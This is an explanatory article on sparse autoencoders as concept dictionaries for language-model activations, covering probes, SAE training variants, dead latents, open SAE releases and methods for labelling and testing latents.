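# Sparse autoencoders as a dictionary of concepts for studying what a language model represents and knows

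## Activations, concepts and what it means for a model to know something

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a short list of items from a large dictionary. The SAE learns these items from data without anyone specifying them in advance, yet many match things people can name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million items for Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found items for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sarcasm.

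The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations as well as their outputs. The field exists because nobody decides what the billions of numbers in a language model should come to represent. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts them until the model predicts text well. A dictionary of concepts is one way to look at what they represent, but it is harder to know what to conclude from it. Templeton and colleagues also found items for lying and deception, and they warned against reading too much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Plain facts need the same care, because a model can know that Paris is the capital of France in at least four senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

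### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all the language models that interpretability researchers study are transformers. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model, and each layer updates the vector at every token position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and "Paris" should get most of the probability.

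A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can take in something from the vector at "France". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

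where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the same vectors after the attention update alone. At any depth, then, the vector at a position is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added there. This running sum is the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token: the residual stream at "France" after layer 12, for instance. Activations exist only while the model processes a text. The weights, which are the numbers that training has fixed, stay the same from one text to the next.

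The MLP has an inside of its own:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a much longer one, and the function $\sigma$ is then applied to each number separately. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ set negative numbers to zero. $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each number in the longer vector, after $\sigma$ is applied, is the output of one *neuron*. The neuron's row of $W_1$ determines which patterns make it fire, and its column of $W_2$ determines what it adds to the stream.

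*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traced this prompt with path patching, which replaces the signal between two parts of the model with the signal from a different prompt and records how the output changes. MLPs in layers 0, 1, 6 and 9 to 14 built up the vector at "France". Seven attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) between layers 14 and 21 then used that vector to raise the score of the capital. Most of the computation behind the answer happened at the country's name, some way before the position where the answer appears.

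### Concepts as directions

Some neurons stand for a single concept, but many do not, so labelling neurons is not enough to read a model. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to stand for one concept. Neurons are distinct units because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing singles out the coordinates of the residual stream in this way. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get essentially the same computation.

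The *linear representation hypothesis* is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any coordinate axis. If $\phi$ is the direction for "France", then the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly an activation $h$ expresses France, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the model's output towards France. The idea draws heavily on older work on word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly equal to the difference between "man" and "woman".

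The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that every feature, meaning every property the model itself represents, is a direction. This version has clear counterexamples. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect studies showing that some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is well supported, but it can't be used to predict whether a given concept is one. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a simple linear map takes a country to its capital, but no such map takes a company to its chief executive, although the models had learned both kinds of fact well. The difference seems to be related to how often the two names occur together in the training text. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for one model, one layer,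 one feature and one set of texts at a time.

The second idea concerns numbers. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. It has room for vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles, and their number can grow exponentially with $d$, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains. The *superposition* hypothesis is that models exploit this and represent more features than they have dimensions. The price is interference. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions of length one, $h = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

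$$\phi_j^\top h = \alpha_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \alpha_i\, \phi_i^\top \phi_j$$

and the second term is leakage from everything else that happens to be active. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which puts them less than a degree off a right angle. With 20 other features active at equal strength, the leakage comes to about 7% of the signal. With 4,096 of them active it would be as large as the signal itself. So the arrangement pays only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language, since hardly any sentence concerns Rwanda and HTTP requests together.

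Superposition would also explain why one neuron fires for both citations and Korean. When thousands of directions share a smaller number of neurons, each neuron contributes to many directions. Together, the two hypotheses give researchers a reason to look for a large number of directions, only a few of which are active on any given token, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them. Superposition is still disputed. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis rather than an established fact, partly because neurons can respond to unrelated things even when features don't outnumber neurons.

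### What a probe shows

The older way to find a concept's direction is to ask for the concept by name. A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train with labelled examples to read one chosen property from activations. Suppose the question is whether an athlete is a basketball player. One runs several hundred athletes' names through the model, records the activation at the last token of each name at some layer, and labels it 1 for basketball players and 0 for everyone else. One then fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

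$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second, and checks the result on names that played no part in the fitting. If the probe does well on those, the sport is decodable from the activation. That is already informative. The words "Michael Jordan" do not mention basketball, so the information must have come from the weights. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised picture of how: attention carries "Michael" over to "Jordan", an MLP recognises the combination, and the same MLP adds "plays basketball" to the stream.

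A probe can score well by detecting something other than the intended concept. If most of the basketball players in the sample are American and most of the others are not, a direction for nationality will do nearly as well as one for sport. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy. This catches a probe flexible enough to learn anything, but it would not catch the nationality shortcut. A low score can also mislead, because the model may represent the same information under a different description. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone", which nobody had tried at first, reached 99%.

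Even a probe that has found exactly the right property shows only that the information can be decoded. It does not show that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the information, which could be left over from an earlier step. To test for use, one has to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activation,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and letting the remaining layers run on what is left. If the output suffers, the model was relying on that direction. If it does not, the matter stays open, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

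Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, show that information can be easy to decode from a model's activations at a layer where removing it has little effect on the answer. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 36 layers, which continent a country is in. For each of 24 pairs of countries, they computed a direction at the end of the question that separated one country from the other, after removing the part that carried the continents, and tested it on two new wordings of the question. The direction identified the right country on all 96 test questions at every layer. Deleting it did more damage than random changes of the same size only from layer 28 onwards. Even at layer 32, where the damage peaked, the model still ranked the correct continent higher on all 96 questions. Moving the activation along the direction to the other country's side changed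 15 answers, while replacing the whole activation with the one from the question about the other country changed all 96. The early-layer results are less conclusive because the edits changed only the last position, so later layers could still retrieve the country from its own token, such as "Kenya".

### Four senses of knowing that Paris is the capital of France

The link from France to Paris is **stored in the weights**, so it persists while the model is translating a recipe. Beckmann compares it to a standing disposition, as opposed to a belief that is active at the moment. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) separates such knowledge from memorisation, such as remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". In practice the two are hard to tell apart. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as stored if the model can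 supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, but a model could pass that test by remembering the passage. By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 hold 95–98% of 2,150 facts.

A model doesn't necessarily store a fact in a single place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks, so completing "The capital of France is" and judging a statement about Paris may draw on partly different weights. A fact can also be partly stored. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned new facts one after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. When it had learned those earlier facts from repeated statements, about 69% of the original gain in their log-probability remained.

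**Encoded in a present activation.** While the model reads "The capital of France is", some activation may carry the information that the capital is Paris. Which activations carry it depends on the layer and position. At "France" in an early layer, the activation presumably carries the country but perhaps not yet the capital, so a probe that detects France there doesn't show that Paris is encoded. When the model reads a recipe, the fact may not be in any activation, even though the weights are the same. Probes and sparse autoencoders take activations as input, so they provide direct evidence only about this sense of knowing.

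One way to test whether a model uses a concept to compute its answer is to swap in another concept and see whether the answer changes. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that, given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 encodes Texas at the token "Dallas" from about layer 7, and that swapping Texas for California there makes it answer Sacramento. The same experiments included prompts that asked for the capital of the country containing a given city. In 77% of these, the capital became readable no later than the country, as one would expect if the model had memorised a shortcut from city to capital. A model asked for the capital of the country that contains Lyon might therefore encode France and answer "Paris" without using France to get the answer. The matching test would be to swap France for Italy and see whether the model answers Rome.

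A fact is **expressed in the answer** when the model writes it, for example by answering "Paris". The model may write "Paris" without having stored the fact, because the prompt mentioned Paris or because Paris is a safe guess for a question about a French city. It may also have stored the fact but fail to write it. Calderon and colleagues found that the models that stored nearly all the facts could not recall 25–33% of the facts unless they were allowed to reason first. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but counts as known only if the model correctly answers four questions, two of them in reverse.

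Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap differently. They scored a model's knowledge of a fact by how often it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, such as "Paris" above "London", and compared rankings from the model's output probabilities with rankings from a probe on its activations. On about 1,700 harder questions, such as who wrote a book or who married whom, the probe scored 40% higher on average across three open models, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe was given the right answer to rank, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

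## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary from activations

If the linear representation and superposition hypotheses hold, an activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder learns such a description from a large collection of unlabelled activations.

### The algorithm

Researchers choose one site in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they run a large amount of text through it and store the activation at each token. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream at the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and because the residual stream is narrower than the inside of an MLP, so training takes less compute. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe shuffling the stored activations and rescaling them all by one constant,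 so that the same settings work for models of different sizes. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also removed activations of extreme length, which came most often from the first token of a text.

An SAE has two halves. The *encoder* turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into a list of $M$ strengths, one per latent, with $M$ many times larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

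Multiplying $x$ by row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and adding the bias gives the *pre-activation* of latent $i$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. The *decoder* adds up what is left:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$, column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the dictionary direction of latent $i$. The encoder row determines when a latent fires, and the decoder column determines what it adds when it does. The two usually start out equal and drift apart during training. Whatever the sum misses is the reconstruction error,

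$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

which can contain information the model uses as well as noise.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases, a few thousand activations at a time, to lower the average of a loss. The one that Templeton and colleagues used is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared length of $e$. The second is an *L1 penalty*, the sum of the strengths, each multiplied by the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ of its direction. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a short list of active latents. A dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can write the same activation in infinitely many ways, so the problem would have no useful answer without some pressure towards few latents. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could halve every strength and double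 the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some SAEs prevent this by fixing every direction at length one.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a dictionary of three directions of length one, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with no decoder bias, and the activation $x = (1.2, 1.6)$. The dictionary can rebuild it exactly in more than one way:

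$$(1.2,\,1.6) = 2\,d_3 = 1.2\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2$$

The squared error is zero in both cases, so the losses differ only in the L1 penalty, which is 2 for the third latent alone and 2.8 for the other two together. Training therefore favours the single latent. This follows from the loss and would happen even if the language model had really added two separate features. For example, if $d_1$ stood for "red" and $d_2$ for "car", and the two often occurred together in these proportions, a single "red car" latent would still have the lower penalty.

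The encoder has to find the sparse solution in a single step, and whether it can depends on the choice of $\sigma$. If the encoder rows equal the directions, the pre-activations are 1.2, 1.6 and $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2$. The early SAEs used a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With no bias, all three latents fire and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), which is twice as long as the activation. A bias of −1.6 on each latent lowers the pre-activations to −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so only the third latent fires, but at 0.4 instead of 2. The reconstruction is then (0.24, 0.32), and the squared length of the error, (0.96, 1.28), is 64% of the activation's squared length.

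The problem is that the bias controls both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Larger encoder weights only partly help. Multiplying the third row by 5 and using a bias of −8 gives exactly 2 for this activation, but an activation of length 1.8 in the same direction would give 1, and one of length 2.2 would give 3.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, separated the two jobs with a function called JumpReLU:

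$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With no bias, a threshold $\theta$ of 1.7 sets the first two latents to zero and leaves the third at its full strength of 2, so the reconstruction is exact. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. With $k = 1$, it also leaves the third latent at 2.

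The L1 penalty shrinks strengths even when the encoder is perfect. If only the third latent is active, at strength $a$, the loss is $(2 - a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.8, below the true strength of 2.

### What each rule assumes

An L1 penalty grows with a latent's activation, so it penalizes a strongly present concept more than a faintly present one. JumpReLU SAEs usually replace it with an *L0 penalty*, which adds a fixed $\lambda$ to the loss for every active latent. This better matches the goal of using few latents, but it is harder to train. For most activations, moving a threshold slightly doesn't affect how many latents are active, and for a few the count jumps, so the penalty's ordinary gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate a slope from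 the activations for which the latent's pre-activation falls in a narrow window around the threshold. Training lowers the threshold if the latent removes more squared error than $\lambda$ in those borderline cases, and raises it if the latent removes less.

TopK needs no sparsity penalty because it directly limits the number of active latents. It assumes that every token needs the same number, though a surname probably needs more than a comma. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this assumption by applying the limit to a whole batch. With $B$ activations, the rule keeps the $Bk$ largest values among all their latents, so complicated tokens can have more active latents and simple ones fewer. After training, one fixed threshold for all latents replaces this rule, as Barez and colleagues explain, so that a token's active latents do not depend on the other texts in the batch.

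Two more activations show the differences. The activation (3, 0) is the first direction at strength 3, and (0.3, 0.4) is the third direction at strength 0.5. The encoder rows again equal the directions, and the three activations form one batch.

| Rule | (1.2, 1.6) | (3, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias −1.6 | third at 0.4 | first at 1.4, third at 0.2 | none |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.7 | third at 2 | first at 3, third at 1.8 | none |
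| BatchTopK, average of 1 | third at 2 | first at 3, third at 1.8 | none |
| TopK, k = 1 | third at 2 | first at 3 | third at 0.5 |

On (3, 0), JumpReLU wrongly activates the third latent, because a strong enough activation along $d_1$ also scores highly on its neighbour $d_3$. Training would move the encoder weights to make such mistakes rarer, but no flat boundary can put every multiple of $d_3$ on one side and every multiple of $d_1$ and $d_2$ on the other. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary exists. TopK compares latents with each other, so it can separate concepts by angle. But it relies on every concept taking up the same number of dimensions. A concept spread over a plane, like the circle of weekdays,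 may need more latents than a concept with a single direction, and TopK cannot use more for it.

BatchTopK selects the same latents here as a threshold of 1.7, including the mistake on (3, 0). It assumes that strengths are comparable across tokens, so a token whose activation is weak throughout may get no latents. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK also assumes that each token's number of active latents is independent of that of other tokens, and that all sets of latents of a given size are equally likely. Running text doesn't fit these assumptions, since a topic tends to stay active for several sentences.

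In practice the newer rules perform similarly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents at three depths of Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that, for the same number of active latents, JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK and often slightly better. Randomly chosen latents were about equally easy to interpret under both. BatchTopK rebuilds activations better than TopK, but Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe its comparison with JumpReLU as mixed. Dictionaries with similar average scores can still contain different concepts. Hindupur and colleagues found that an SAE misses concepts whose arrangement does not fit its assumptions, so a concept absent from one dictionary may appear in another trained on the same activations.

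### Choosing the width and the number of active latents

The researcher still has to choose the *width* $M$ and the average number of active latents per token, known as L0. With TopK, the researcher sets L0 directly, while with an L1 penalty, the researcher sets $\lambda$ and measures the resulting L0. Anthropic trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a small four-layer transformer. As $\lambda$ increased from 2 to 5 to 10, L0 fell from about 82 to 33 to fewer than 9, and the error on a normalised scale rose from 10% to 16% to 25%.

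The usual measure of quality is the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. It cannot settle the choice, because in general it improves with every latent added. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could rebuild everything perfectly: it would simply have an entry for each possible activation, and would reveal nothing about their structure. At the other extreme, once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions, rebuilding the activation becomes trivial. A larger $k$ can also do harm well before that point. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with $k = 20$ and only 23.4% with $k = 50$. Nobody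 knows the true number of features in a real activation, so there is no such check for a language model.

Cost therefore decides a good deal. The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the width multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many small SAEs to see how best to divide a given amount of computation between the two, and then extrapolated. The best loss fell roughly as a power of the computation spent, and the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance after full training as

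$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

where $n$ is now the width. At $k = 32$ the formula gives about 36% for 1 million latents and 30% for 16 million. The second term does not depend on width at all, so on this fit about 20% would remain unexplained however many latents one added. They also found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

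*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends using a dictionary of 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active, for most people who are looking for latents connected to some behaviour. How the dictionary changes with its width or random starting point affects how much a researcher can conclude from a single latent.

### Dead latents

A wide dictionary may also have far fewer usable latents than its nominal size, because some stop firing during training. When a latent is zero on an activation, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its weights doesn't alter that, so gradient descent does not update them. A latent that becomes zero on every activation therefore stays that way. Researchers commonly call a latent dead if it has not fired once in 10 million tokens.

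Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they did nothing to prevent it. To reduce this, they started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, so that each latent at first responds to its own direction. They also added a second, smaller loss that trains the dead latents closest to firing to reconstruct the error $e$ left by the live ones. This gives dead latents a gradient again and moves them towards what the dictionary is still missing. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. A later recipe from Anthropic, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, gets a similar effect from a small penalty on latents that do not fire.

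In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. They trained all three with ReLU and an L1 penalty. They already started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, but their loss had no extra term for dead latents. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Only about 12 million latents in the largest dictionary ever fired, fewer than the roughly 15 million in OpenAI's dictionary a month later, although OpenAI's had fewer latents in total. Anthropic had reported in April that under 1% of latents died when it used its training recipe on small models, but that result did not carry over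 to the larger Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Open dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Outside researchers cannot collect activations from Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, because their makers have not released the weights, so most current work relies on dictionaries for open models. Google has released the widest range. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release on 19 December. The loss penalises the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target, rather than adding a fixed penalty for each active latent. This let McDougall and colleagues set the number of active latents to about 10, 50, 100 or 150. A further penalty removed all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, since such frequent latents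 tend to be harder to interpret.

Deng and colleagues released TopK dictionaries for seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. All except Qwen3.5-27B are base models. The team trained the SAEs with the same kind of second loss that OpenAI used, and almost all of them ended training with a negligible number of dead latents.

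*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., June 2026) describes JumpReLU dictionaries for the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models. He, Wang and colleagues trained the dictionaries on a public collection of educational web pages, which makes the work easier to repeat than the other two suites, whose training text is private. At the time, they promised to release the weights in "the coming months".

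| Suite | Models | Sites | Latents per dictionary | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | residual stream, MLP output and attention output, every layer | 16K or 256K; up to 1M at four layers | 10 to 150 |
| Deng and colleagues | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | residual stream, every layer | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, instruction-tuned | the same three sites, every layer; for 8B only the residual stream of layers 0–8 | 16K or 65K | 80 or 160 |

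The "millions" in the title of the June paper are a total over many separate dictionaries. With 65,536 latents at three sites in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, the count already reaches 5.5 million. Each dictionary is far smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the total must include many repeats, since McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs at different layers often had latents for roughly the same concept. The evidence also doesn't fully support the word "interpretable", because He and colleagues tested only reconstruction and one use of the latents, making a model refuse requests, and left labelling the latents to future work.

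Quality figures are harder to compare than sizes. Besides measuring variance explained, researchers replace the original activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found that this harmed predictions more at the residual stream than at the MLP or attention outputs, although the SAEs explained similar shares of variance at all three. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found the most harm at the attention outputs. At the other two sites, the reconstructions worked well in the first two layers, much worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better after that. Raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions, so a dictionary can improve on one measure without improving much on the other.

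*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) provides a rare comparison across suites. It measures fidelity as $1 - \lVert e \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$ at the last token of each prompt, and most of the prompts asked for translations. The ReLU in the worked example would score 0.2 on this scale. Gemma Scope 2 scored 0.90 to 0.96 on Gemma 3 4B, depending on the layer. The Qwen dictionaries of Deng and colleagues scored 0.45 to 0.73 on Qwen3.5-9B, and Llama Scope, an older suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.26 to 0.55. Some of the gap may come from the set-up. The Gemma dictionary had 262,000 latents against 64,000 for Qwen, and this measure, unlike variance explained, rises when a dictionary reconstructs what all activations have in common. Low fidelity still limited the experiments. On Qwen, reconstruction error dominated one of the edited activations to be tested, and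 on Llama, fidelity was too low to test whether latents could switch the output language.

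## How latents are given concept labels and how the labels are tested

Training gives each latent an encoder row, a dictionary direction and an index number, but no name. Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts on which latent 31,164,353 fires in their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and named it the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Such a label is a hypothesis about the latent, and researchers can test it in several ways.

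### From activating texts to a label and a score

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so language models do most of the labelling. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, and keep the passages on which the latent fires most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what they share.
3. Give only the description to a language model, and have it predict which other passages make the latent fire.

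For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label each latent from up to 15 passages. A separate GPT-4o-mini then used the label to judge whether the latent fired on each of 100 passages. The latent had fired on 50 of them, at various strengths, and the other 50 were random passages on which it had not. The score is the share of correct judgements, so guessing gives 0.5.

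Other tests vary the third step. In the oldest, *simulation*, a language model predicts the latent's strength at every token, which takes a lot of compute. In *detection*, the model only has to pick out the passages where the latent fires. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends combining detection and fuzzing, because a label can pass one of them for the wrong reason. For example, if a latent fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, the label "the word bank" does well at fuzzing because it is enough to recognise correct marks. It does worse at detection because it also matches passages about money. The same paper describes a *surprisal* score, which measures how much the label helps a language model predict a passage's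 text, and whether it helps more when the latent fires in that passage.

Random passages make an easy test for a label, because few of them come close to the concept. Templeton and colleagues used near misses when they labelled a latent by hand. The latent fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. "Typos in code" was too narrow, because the latent also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. They settled on "errors in code", but suspected that other latents cover other kinds of error.

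### Specificity and the Golden Gate Bridge latent

A label can be wrong in two ways. The latent may fire where the concept is absent, or stay silent where the concept is present. Interpretability researchers call the corresponding measures specificity and sensitivity:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent fires})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent fires} \mid \text{concept present})$$

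(Statisticians would call the first of these precision, and use "specificity" for something else.)

To measure the specificity of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of its firings on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the bridge was irrelevant to the whole passage. A 1 meant that the connection was vague or far from the token where the latent fired, and a 2 meant that it was loose but near that token. A 3 meant that the label cleanly identified the text at that token. Essentially all the strong firings were on references to the bridge. As the firings got weaker, the ratings fell and more of the texts were about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, tourist attractions and monuments.

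Templeton and colleagues list several possible explanations for the drift. A weak activation in Claude may represent low confidence that the bridge is present, or things related to the bridge. The dictionary may have failed to separate neighbouring concepts, or directions that are not quite at right angles may interfere with each other. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only when the activation is weak.

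Because of this drift, a label based on a latent's strongest examples may misdescribe most of what the latent does. Weak firings are much more common than strong ones, and judging by Claude 3 Opus's ratings, a typical firing of this latent seems to have little to do with the bridge. This matters most to someone tracing a computation, because later layers receive the weak firings too. If the model uses them for something else, deleting the latent also removes that function, which the label doesn't describe.

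Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had already answered this objection by arguing that very weak firings probably mean little. Setting them to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse, and the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This answer works better if firings are weighted by strength than if they are simply counted. If a latent fires 90 times at strength 0.1 and 10 times at strength 5, the weak firings are 90% of the total number but only 15% of the total strength. A label that fits only the strong firings is then a fair summary of the latent's influence, though it doesn't fit most of its firings. The answer is weaker when many latents fire faintly on the same token, since their contributions can add up. Readers of a dictionary should check how strong a firing is, relative to the latent's maximum, before relying on the label.

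### Sensitivity

The standard score barely measures sensitivity. Suppose one passage in 10,000 is about watermelons, and a latent labelled "watermelon" fires on only half of those. The latent then misses about one passage in 20,000, and a random sample of 50 passages on which it doesn't fire has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of including one it missed. The latent would get a near-perfect score despite missing half of the passages about watermelons.

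Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity, because it requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The Golden Gate Bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on every sentence. This is good evidence that the latent doesn't depend on the English name, but the sentences are such clear examples of the concept that they don't show whether the latent responds to less obvious ones.

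In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested sensitivity on a larger scale and without labels. For each latent, they collected 15 short snippets on which it fired. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the latent fire. Leaving out the label keeps a bad description from lowering the latent's measured sensitivity. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to make the latent fire, apparently because some labels were too general.

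The test used a dictionary of about a million latents for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Most well-labelled latents were therefore sensitive, but the label score was a poor predictor of sensitivity, with a correlation of only 0.24.

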